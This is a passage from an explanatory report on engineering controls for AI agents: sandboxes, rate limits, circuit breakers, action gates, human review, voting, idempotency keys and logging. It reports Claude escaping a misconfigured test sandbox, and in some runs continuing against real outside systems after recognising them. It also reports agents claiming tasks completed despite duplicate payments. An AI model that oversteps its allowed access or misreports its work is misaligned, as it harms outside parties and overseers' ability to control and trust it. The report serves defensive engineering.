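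These figures suggest why the mistake could stay hidden for months. Even if only some of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, very few misused it, so a few hundred uneventful runs would have been almost no evidence that the environment was closed. It is much faster to test the connection directly by having a program inside the environment try to open a known website. A single success shows that the network is open.

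The prompt made the problem worse because it said Claude had no internet access. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, at least at first. In some runs, it recognized that a system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. A month later, it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

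Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The company has since introduced stricter practices for cybersecurity tests, both its own and its partners':

- By default, the environment has no internet access and connects only to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside.
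- The tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model first searches the sandbox for weaknesses, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for other routes.
- Prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

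Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for similar problems. It found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. Such mistakes therefore seem fairly common, even at a company that builds sandboxes.

### Testing the limits and adding a second layer

The refund company can test its own limits in a similar way. Before each release, a program uses one of the agent's tokens to try to open another customer's record, refund $501 and export the customer list. All three attempts should fail. The program should also confirm that a permitted $40 refund on a dummy order succeeds. Without this check, an offline payment system would pass the refund test because it rejects every refund. The company has to repeat these tests whenever anyone changes the permissions, and they cover only the openings its engineers thought of.

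Tests like these would not have found the unknown flaw in OpenAI's sandbox. To guard against such flaws, the company needs a second layer that still works when the first fails. As with a second agent that checks the first, the extra layer adds little if both layers fail for the same reason, for example because an engineer copied a wrong setting into both.

The layers should therefore work differently, and different people should configure them if possible. For example, the company could ask its payment provider to reject any refund above $500 as well. If an engineer then gives the agent's tokens too many permissions, the provider's cap still holds. The company also has to maintain the second cap. If it raises its own limit to $800 and forgets to tell the provider, valid refunds of $600 will fail until someone finds out why.

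## Rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still do a lot of damage by repeating a permitted action too often. In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small rented servers. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose to use five machines with 48 virtual processors each. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating more copies of everything. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

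Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool indefinitely, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one, the program calls the model again whenever its output requests another web search. The program adds each request to the text it sends, so every round costs more than the last, and the loop stops only if the model produces a different kind of output. Popular agent frameworks let developers cap the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave the cap out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. Less than 1 percent of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the scanner can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that don't appear in the code.

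*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, mostly from public bug reports. Retry loops were the largest group in a wider catalog, with 27 of 110 entries. The most expensive case cost about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported such problems, so the catalog shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

### Retry storms and metastable failure

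Repeated requests can also bring down the service that receives them. Programs usually send a failed request again, which helps if the failure was brief. But if the service is overloaded, every retry adds to the load. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700:

1. A background task temporarily cuts the capacity to 600.
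2. Requests time out and clients send them again, so the load doubles to 1,400.
3. The background task ends and the capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

This is a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the concept to computer science in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A post on Marc's Blog (2021) welcomed the paper but pointed out that control engineers and others had long known about such problems.

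If clients retry each request once, the service in the example is sure to recover by itself only when it receives fewer than 500 new requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally until something overloads it, and then retries can keep it overloaded. Companies run services in this range because it is cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

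Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, though some public reports were too vague to confirm that the failures were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and engineers usually had to reduce load before the system could recover. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. If the support agent tries a lookup three times, its tool software tries each lookup three times, and the order service queries the database up to three times per request, one question can lead to 27 queries. An agent may respond to a failure by switching tools or starting more agents, which adds load that a simple retry limit doesn't count.

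On August 17, 2026, the code-hosting service GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours. It began when traffic reached a new peak and a component failed to scale, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). A bug in the code editor VS Code then caused users' copies to retry failed requests to a login service. Traffic to that service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000, according to the analysis quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026). GitHub couldn't fix the editor on everyone's computer during the outage, so its engineers blocked the requests on GitHub's side and let traffic back in gradually.

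Agents contributed to the load but, as far as the published accounts show, didn't cause the retry storm. In its May availability report, GitHub (2026) attributed its traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. Monthly commits, or saved code changes, grew from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August. But the company blames the outage on insufficient capacity and the retry bug.

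### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. A common way to enforce one is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at a rate of r per minute. At each request, the software calculates

permits = min(b, permits + r × minutes since the last update)

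If there is at least one permit, the software removes one and allows the action. Otherwise the action has to wait or fails. In any period of T minutes, the number of actions that pass is therefore at most

b + rT

because the bucket can start with b permits and gain rT more.

With b = 5 and r = 1, the support agent can pay five refunds at once and then one a minute. If it starts paying wrong refunds and the company takes ten minutes to shut it down, at most 5 + 1 × 10 = 15 payments go through. Without a limit, an agent making 100 payments a second would attempt 60,000 in that time. At $500 each, the 15 refunds cost $7,500, while the unlimited agent would empty the company's $5 million payment account in 100 seconds.

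The company also needs a limit on total payments. If 1,000 agents each have their own bucket, a shared fault can cause 15,000 payments in ten minutes, or $7.5 million at $500 each. A single bucket for all of them with b = 100 and r = 20 would allow only 300 payments, or $150,000. Even if all 10,000 daily runs ended in a refund, the company would pay about seven a minute on average, so a rate of 20 a minute leaves room for busy hours. The individual limits are still useful because without them one faulty agent could use up the shared allowance. When an agent starts other agents, they should share its allowance.

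### Backoff, jitter and concurrency caps

Exponential backoff makes a program wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight, up to some maximum. But if the order database goes down and 1,000 agents fail at the same moment, with backoff alone they all retry together after one second and again two seconds later. With jitter, each agent waits a random time between zero and the current delay. When that delay is eight seconds, the 1,000 retries arrive at about 125 a second. This randomness makes the system safer by spreading out the retries, just as independent sampling keeps errors from coinciding.

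A retry budget limits the total number of retries, whereas backoff only spreads them out. If retries are capped at 10 percent of new requests, the load of 700 in the earlier example can rise only to 770, so the service recovers as soon as its capacity returns to 1,000. After the August outage, GitHub started applying retry limits and retry budgets across its services.

These mechanisms depend on the software detecting a failure. In May, GitHub's own requests to create virtual machines hit an internal rate limit, but the response code they received didn't trigger the existing backoff. About 13.5 percent of jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

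A concurrency cap limits how many actions can be in progress at once. If a company allows 20 open database calls and each takes two seconds, its agents can make at most ten calls a second. If each call starts taking ten seconds, the maximum falls to two a second. The cap therefore lowers the load when the database slows down, which a fixed rate limit doesn't do.

### Step and spending budgets

A budget ends a run once it reaches a set limit on steps, time or money. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer networks, argues that budgets control costs and also set a fixed point at which an agent must stop, pass the problem to a human or undo its changes.

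A company can choose a step limit from its records of successful runs. If 99 percent of them finish within 12 steps and almost all within 20, a limit of 12 would interrupt about 100 runs a day that would have succeeded, while a limit of 20 would let a stuck run take at most eight more steps.

Spending limits work only if the software checks them before the money is spent. Amazon's billing data can be up to 24 hours late, so a budget alert based on it couldn't have stopped the DN42 agent in time. InfoQ recommends alerts when large machines are created, which Amazon logs within minutes, and rules that forbid agents to create them. If the DN42 costs had built up evenly over 24 hours, stopping the agent after ten minutes would have kept them to about $45.

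Automatic payment removes even the spending limit set by a prepaid balance. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, discovered at dinner that a weekend coding session had cost him $1,000. The provider had charged it to a card set up for automatic renewal.

Agents that share a budget can overspend even if each checks the balance first. With $10 left, two agents may both see $10 and then spend $8 each. To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. In Khan's test, a version without this protection exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while each of three versions with it stayed within budget in all 30.

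Nobody knows a model call's exact cost in advance, so the software has to reserve a generous estimate. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money in a prepaid account. The method also can't guarantee a spending limit for reasoning models, whose providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output length doesn't cover.

### Circuit breakers

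A circuit breaker stops all calls once failures pass a threshold, whereas a rate limit keeps letting some through no matter how many fail. The breaker's three states are named after those of an electrical circuit, in which current flows when the switch is closed.

| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All calls go through | Too many recent failures open the breaker |
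| Open | The software rejects every call at once | After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few trial calls go through | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

The breaker on the order database could open when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed, wait 30 seconds and then allow three trial calls, so that a recovering database doesn't receive all the traffic at once. GitHub had no automatic breaker when a burst of events overloaded one of its databases on August 26. According to its August report (GitHub, 2026), engineers had to reduce the traffic by hand. They set the limit slightly too high at first and then restored traffic step by step. The incident lasted almost three hours.

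A breaker that counts failed calls would miss a runaway refund agent, because the payment system reports each wrong refund as a success. The company needs a second breaker that opens when the number of refunds in a minute exceeds a threshold. The table shows the trade-off for three thresholds if the company normally pays an average of seven independent refunds a minute and a fault adds ten wrong ones.

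| Refunds in one minute that open the breaker | False trips | Average time to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 8 a day | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 | About one every 16 days | 4 minutes |
| 25 | About one in 18 years | 25 minutes |

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false trip costs $500, the fault occurs once a year and each wrong refund is $40, the yearly cost is about $13,000 with a threshold of 20 and $10,000 with a threshold of 25. If each wrong refund is $500 instead, the lower threshold is much better, because it costs about $31,000 a year and the higher one about $123,000.

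Real claims also arrive in clusters. After a storm delays thousands of parcels, a breaker set for ordinary days could stop refunds when customers need them most. Before enabling the breaker, the company can run it without letting it stop anything and count how often it would have tripped. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations in a method engineers can use to find out how much load a service can take before it is at risk of a metastable failure.

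GitHub's reports show what faulty or overly strict controls can cost:

- In September 2025, a change to a rate limiter accidentally blocked every request it handled and disrupted most features of Copilot for 25 minutes, according to GitHub (2025).
- In February 2026, limits that were too low for actual demand made agents fail for about half of the VS Code users who were running Claude Opus 4.6 in Copilot, as GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports.
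- In May 2026, an automated account review suspended the account that GitHub's own automation service uses. No new jobs could start for an hour and a half.

### What happened in automated trading

Stock markets have long had to deal with programs that act faster than people can. On May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, a large fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US market regulators, the program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-speed traders began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

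The program did have a rate limit, but the limit rose with the disturbance. A company would make the same mistake if it capped refunds at a percentage of incoming claims and a faulty agent then generated thousands of claims. (CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed that this sale caused the crash.)

An automatic safeguard at CME then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their recent values, and the exchanges later canceled them. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell slightly less than that. Under the rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts US share trading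 for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The index reached the 7 percent threshold four times in March 2020.

On August 1, 2012, a runaway loop at Knight Capital, an American broker, caused more than four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers and left old code on the eighth. A counter should have stopped the old code once it had filled an order, but the counter no longer worked because Knight had moved it years earlier.

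Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account that held these trades, but no automatic control enforced it. Since 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to check orders against preset financial limits before sending them to an exchange. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under that rule. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

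Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts similar trouble once companies let agents repair outages. An agent that can't fix a complicated fault might keep trying and leave the system even harder for people to understand. A company could guard against this by making the agent call a human after one or two attempts.

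The trading cases are a good guide to the value of enforced limits and quick shutdowns. Knight's loss depended directly on how long the shutdown took, and a limit in the path of each order would have worked without anyone reading an email. But markets have three advantages that most agents' surroundings lack:

- **A central place to stop.** Orders pass through a small number of exchanges, which can halt trading everywhere. Agents act through thousands of separate services, and no one can see or stop all their actions.
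- **A common measure.** A sharp fall in prices is visible to everyone within seconds. A wave of wrong refunds or false fraud notes has no such public signal.
- **Cancellation.** Exchanges can cancel trades at absurd prices under rules that their members have accepted. Nobody can cancel an email that someone has already read.

A pause can also do harm in either setting. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7 percent fall. It tripped twice in the first week, and the regulator suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the breaker halted trading. Agents or customers who expect a refund limit to cut them off might likewise submit claims early and trigger the limit.

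### One harmful action, or many slow ones

All these controls limit how many actions an agent takes, and most don't account for how much harm each action does. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one call. A token bucket must hold at least one permit to allow any work, so even the strictest limit would let through a deletion that the agent is authorized to make. A spending budget wouldn't stop it either, because deleting a database costs almost nothing.

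Slow errors also get past rate limits and circuit breakers. With b = 5 and r = 1, one agent can take 1,445 actions in a day. If the support agent pays one wrong $40 refund an hour, it stays far below the limit, and no breaker opens because every payment succeeds. The company loses about $29,000 in a month. A lower limit would hardly help, because it would stop correct refunds long before it stopped one wrong refund an hour.

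## Checking actions before they happen and undoing them afterwards

One wrong refund an hour stays under every volume cap, so something has to check each refund before the money leaves. Engineers can put an action gate between the agent and the payment system. The agent only proposes an action, and the gate either carries it out or returns an error.

Suppose a customer ordered three lamps at $40 each and one was missing from the parcel. The support agent's output is a proposed $40 refund on order 5512.

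| Step | What happens to the proposed refund | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The gate turns the model's text into an action and its fields | Code |
| Validate against a schema | It confirms that the order number is present and the amount is a number | Code |
| Test against fixed rules | It confirms that the order exists, that $40 is below the $500 limit, and that the customer paid at least that much | Code |
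| Simulate | It calculates the result without paying: one order changes, and $80 stays refundable | Code |
| Ask for approval | A $40 refund skips this step, which is for costly or irreversible actions | A person |
| Execute | The payment system sends the money | Code |
| Record | The gate stores the proposal, the result of each check and the payment system's answer | Code |

A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the values each field may take. A dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out, matters most for actions that can affect many records. If an agent tries to remove duplicate customer records and the dry run shows that the action would delete 99,000 of 100,000 records, a rule can block it.

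The checks are deterministic code, so the same proposal and database contents always produce the same result, however much the model's proposals vary. As with the enforced refund limit, engineers can verify the checks with a few test requests. Those tests stay valid when the provider updates the model, because the checks don't use a model.

An agent that is free to keep trying after a rejection may eventually get a wrong action past the gate. Suppose the model leaves out the order number, gets an error, and fills in a guess. If 5 percent of its guesses happen to match a refundable order, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten different guesses will pass. The gate should therefore pass the case to a person after two or three rejections.

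Even a gate that applies its rules perfectly can let a wrong action through. Suppose the claim arrives by email from Anna Berg, and two customers with that name have each recently bought a $40 lamp. The agent opens the wrong customer's record and proposes a refund on her order. The refund goes through because the message is well formed, the order exists, the amount is within the limit and the agent has permission to pay. A rule that compares the sender's address with the address on file would catch this mistake, but only if someone had thought to add it beforehand. No rule of this kind can establish that a lamp was really missing.

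### Faults between the model and the program

Many faults in agent software occur where a model's output enters an ordinary program. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed bug reports and merged code changes from 40 open-source projects, then analyzed a sample of 385 faults by hand. They sorted the faults into 34 types and recorded 361 root causes, of which these were the most common:

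| Root cause | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema mismatch | 28.0% | One component produces data in a form the next one doesn't expect |
| Dependency drift | 21.9% | An outside software library changes and breaks the agent program |
| State management | 14.1% | Parts of the program disagree about what the agent has already done |
| Unstable model interface | 11.6% | The model provider changes how programs must call the model |
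| Lost errors | 8.0% | A failure happens, but the program hides it or passes on a vague message |

Schema validation addresses the largest group. In a typical case, a function in one project returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values, and the program crashed. For a refund desk, a crash before payment is one of the better outcomes, since no money moves. A program that keeps running after an error is more dangerous. For example, one database project hid the errors from a failed deletion, so users could believe the data was gone.

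The sample also contains repeated actions that were not caused by random sampling. In one project, a wrong setting made the whole pipeline run several times, with duplicate tool calls. In another, the framework and the model provider handled streamed answers differently, which triggered redundant tool calls. Problems like these could make a company pay a refund twice even if its model were fully deterministic.

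The study counts reported bugs, not runs, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. It also covers only Python projects, and 234 of the 385 faults come from general frameworks, where installation problems are common. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 84 percent said the list covered the faults they had met, but some wanted it to include semantic failures, in which the output is valid but its meaning is wrong. The refund to the wrong Anna Berg is a semantic failure, and bug trackers will rarely include such cases because nothing in the software broke.

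### How well people check agents

A person who reads the claim might notice the wrong customer, and most companies rely on this kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. The company's earlier article on containment gave a figure of 93 percent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of requests were bad. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to read those.

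Tests with planted errors are more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Attention lapses easily because nearly every request is harmless, approving takes a second, and a refusal delays work the person wants finished. The testers had even less reason to be careful than most users, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also ran the test to support a product change, so the 13.6 percent is a rough guide to what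 a bored reviewer would catch.

Care and skill help, but less than one might hope. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and a coding agent to use. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants still missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

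Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. They found half of the hidden defects in a task that came right after a visible failure, but one in eleven when a faultless task came in between. The groups were small, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

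Better displays don't necessarily make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from finished outputs and need to supervise the work as it happens. Such supervision is hard to provide when agents run thousands of times a day.

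### Approving only what is costly or irreversible

Suppose the company asks its staff to approve all 10,000 refunds a day, at 30 seconds each. That takes 83 hours, the working day of more than ten people. If ten of the refunds are wrong and the reviewers do as well as Anthropic's testers, they catch one or two. A review is worth its cost only if

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × damage > cost of the review

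If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, a careful reviewer catches half the errors, and each review costs $1, then review is worth its cost only when an error would cause more than $2,000 in damage. No refund under the $500 limit meets that threshold. A request to delete the customer database is easily worth reviewing, because almost any such request from a support agent is a mistake and the damage would be $20 million.

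Few actions would need approval under this rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and about 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If the support agent makes 50,000 calls a day and has the same share, staff would have to review 400 requests a day, and two people sharing the work could spend two minutes on each. The 0.8 percent is approximate because it relies on Claude's classification of individual calls. The share also varies a lot between jobs, and it would be far higher for an agent that mostly emails customers.

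Experienced users already work in a similar way. In the same study, people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, although we can't tell from the data whether they interrupt at the right moments.

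Human review requires a way to choose which actions a person sees. For deletions and external emails, code can choose by the tool's name, without relying on the model. In other cases, the choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, which is harder to judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39 percent of one system's cases and 30 percent of the other's. At 10,000 cases a day, the difference is almost 1,000 reviews a day.

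Anthropic and Cursor now use a second model, called a classifier, to do most of this sorting. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier had let through, so also asking a person about every command would have raised the total to only 943. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

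Unlike fixed rules, a classifier can give different verdicts on the same action. Cursor ran its classifier repeatedly, found that some verdicts were unstable, and adjusted it until they became more consistent. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of conversations. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

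### Majority votes and the Six Sigma Agent

The company can also have several agents vote on a claim before anyone pays, which cuts a 10 percent error rate to 2.8 percent if three agents err independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, published in January, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the company Lyzr describe a system that breaks a task into small actions and has five agents on different models answer each one. It adds more agents, up to 13, when the vote is close. They claim the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, the target known in manufacturing as Six Sigma, compared with 50,000 for a single agent.

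The claim rests on independent errors. The paper also contains a formula for errors with a correlation r:

majority's error rate = (1 − r) × rate if independent + r × p

Here p is one agent's error rate. The formula assumes that in a share r of cases all the agents are right or wrong together, so voting doesn't help in those cases. The table applies the formula to the correlations that Patel and colleagues report.

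| Correlation r | 3 agents, each wrong 10% of the time | 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.8% | 1 per million |
| 0.08 (different model families) | 3.4% | 4,000 per million |
| 0.18 (one model, varied temperature) | 4.1% | 9,000 per million |
| 0.42 (one model) | 5.8% | 21,000 per million |

At the paper's best correlation, its formula gives an error rate more than a thousand times the rate the paper claims. The rate is still too high to support the claim under other assumptions. If the correlation arises because some actions are harder than others, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives about 1,900 errors per million. The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, apparently because an algebra mistake swaps the correlated share with the independent one. Solved correctly for 13 agents, the formula allows a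 correlation of about 0.00005.

The rate of 3.4 errors per million actions also seems to have been calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the error figures follow from the formula for independent votes, but for 13 agents that formula gives 1.0 per million. To confirm the 3.4 rate by testing, the researchers would have needed almost 900,000 error-free actions, and the paper doesn't report how many they tested. About 11 percent of votes were close, but if agents made independent errors 5 percent of the time, five agents would split three to two in only about 2 percent of votes. Either some actions must have been much harder than others, or the software that groups similar answers separated some that meant the same thing.

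A system that adds agents only after a close vote can't get down to 3.4 errors in a million. On a yes-or-no question, at least four of the first five agents will agree on the wrong answer about 30 times in a million, even if their errors are independent, and the system will then stop because the vote wasn't close.

Voting is still worthwhile for important decisions. It cuts errors from 50,000 per million to 4,000, and five agents are enough to cut them to about 5,100. A close vote is also a useful sign that a person should review the case. In one of the paper's examples, a 3–2 split over the severity of a security problem led to a human review.

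### Retrying without paying twice

Any check will miss some wrong actions, and some correct actions will happen twice. When the agent requests a refund for a customer and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the request was lost or only the answer was. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, and if it tries again, she may get paid twice.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at the same action. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A full refund is often idempotent because payment systems reject refunds that exceed the order's price, but a $40 refund on a $120 order isn't. In the example below, the first request gets stuck in a queue.

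| Time | Without a key | With the key "claim 7731, missing lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests a $40 refund | The agent requests a $40 refund |
| 10:00:30 | The request times out | The request times out |
| 10:00:35 | The agent checks the list of refunds and finds none | The agent checks the list of refunds and finds none |
| 10:00:40 | The agent tries again, and the system pays $40 | The agent tries again, and the system pays $40 and stores the result under the key |
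| 10:01:30 | The first request leaves the queue, and the system pays another $40 | The first request leaves the queue, and the system finds the key and pays nothing |
| Total paid | $80 | $40 |

The agent in the left column checked before trying again, but its first request had not yet taken effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. A lost request and a late one look the same until the late one takes effect, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will also retry late ones.

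Li tested nine recent models in a simulation with six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injected faults into 25,930 runs. When an action had taken effect but the response was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 percent. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent when every service accepted idempotency keys. Waiting was a poor substitute when delays varied widely, since even waiting an hour before checking left duplicates in 16 percent of runs.

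These rates come from runs with injected faults, so they don't measure how often real agents pay twice. But in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a company can't rely on the agent to notice duplicates.

The remaining 4 percent came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". Whenever an agent reused its original key for a late request, no duplicate occurred. The surrounding software should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a time period. This could fail if the agent's wording varies. If the content includes a reason for the refund and the model writes "lamp missing" first and "missing lamp" later, the two attempts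 get different keys. They also get different keys if one time period ends and another begins between them.

A key based on the claim and the missing item avoids both problems and also covers a second run that starts the same claim from scratch. A key based on the claim alone would block a legitimate refund if a second lamp turned out to be broken.

The payment system also has to store the key for long enough. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) returns the stored result for 24 hours by default. If a refund times out on Friday evening and an agent tries again on Monday, the system treats the retry as a new request.

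### Transactions, compensation and backups

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. When the support agent settles a claim, the company's database can mark the claim as paid and reduce the refundable amount in one transaction. If the program crashes halfway, the database discards both changes. If the transaction also includes the check that the claim is unpaid, two agents working on the same claim can't both pass the check and proceed. But the transaction can't include changes at the bank or in the customer's inbox.

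For steps in outside systems, the company needs compensating actions, new actions that counteract earlier ones. Suppose the agent orders a replacement lamp, books a courier and then finds that the lamp is out of stock. The software cancels the courier, then the order. This doesn't always undo everything, since the courier may keep a fee. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Compensating actions can also time out, so they need their own keys. It helps to put the step that is hardest to reverse last. If the agent emails the customer only after the order and the courier are confirmed, the company won't have to send an apology when either one fails.

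Soft deletion makes a deletion reversible for a while. The database marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate program removes it for good after perhaps 30 days. Railway's 48-hour delay after the PocketOS case works this way. The agent must not have permission to run the final removal, or one wrong command could still erase everything. With soft deletion, the company also keeps data it has told people is gone, which may conflict with privacy law if a customer has asked for erasure.

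Backups protect against wrong edits as well as deletions, but only if the agent can't access them. They should be kept in a separate account, with the credential stored where the agent can't read it. The company also needs to practice restoring them, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

Restoring a backup can cause new errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists a separate kind of harm for outside consequences that a restoration doesn't undo. Suppose a company pays 3,000 refunds of $40 on Tuesday, an agent corrupts the claims database that afternoon, and the engineers restore Monday night's copy. The refunds have been paid, but the database again lists all 3,000 claims as unpaid. If the agents resume work immediately, they could pay another $120,000. The payment system's stored keys would prevent this if they haven't expired. Otherwise, the engineers have to compare the restored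 database with the bank's records before restarting the agents.

None of these methods can bring back disclosed data or a message that someone has already read. The company can delay some of these actions long enough to cancel them, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay helps only if something detects the mistake within those ten minutes.

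## Monitoring agents and detecting silent failures

The company needs a record of every run to notice mistakes in time and explain them later. The agent's final answer isn't enough because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it often doesn't show the step at which two runs diverged.

### What to record

The table lists what engineers would need to reconstruct the run that sent $40 to the wrong Anna Berg.

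| What to record | Example from this run | What it helps engineers find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's exact version name | Whether an update came shortly before the error |
| Full context | The customer's email, the refund policy, the list of tools | What the model had read when it chose an action |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, limit on output length | Whether another random draw could have changed the choice |
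| Tool calls and results | A name search that returned two customers | Whether the tool or the model made the mistake |
| Checks and retries | The action gate approved the refund at the first attempt | Which rule let the error through |
| Identity | The run, the agent and the credential it used | Who acted, and which later entries relied on the result |

When several agents work together, engineers also need to know how events depend on each other. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that logs every exchange with a model or tool, reconstructs their order and dependencies, and stores the result with the task and configuration. Without the dependencies, engineers might see from two logs that a billing agent and an order agent both changed a record, but not which agent had read the other's entry.

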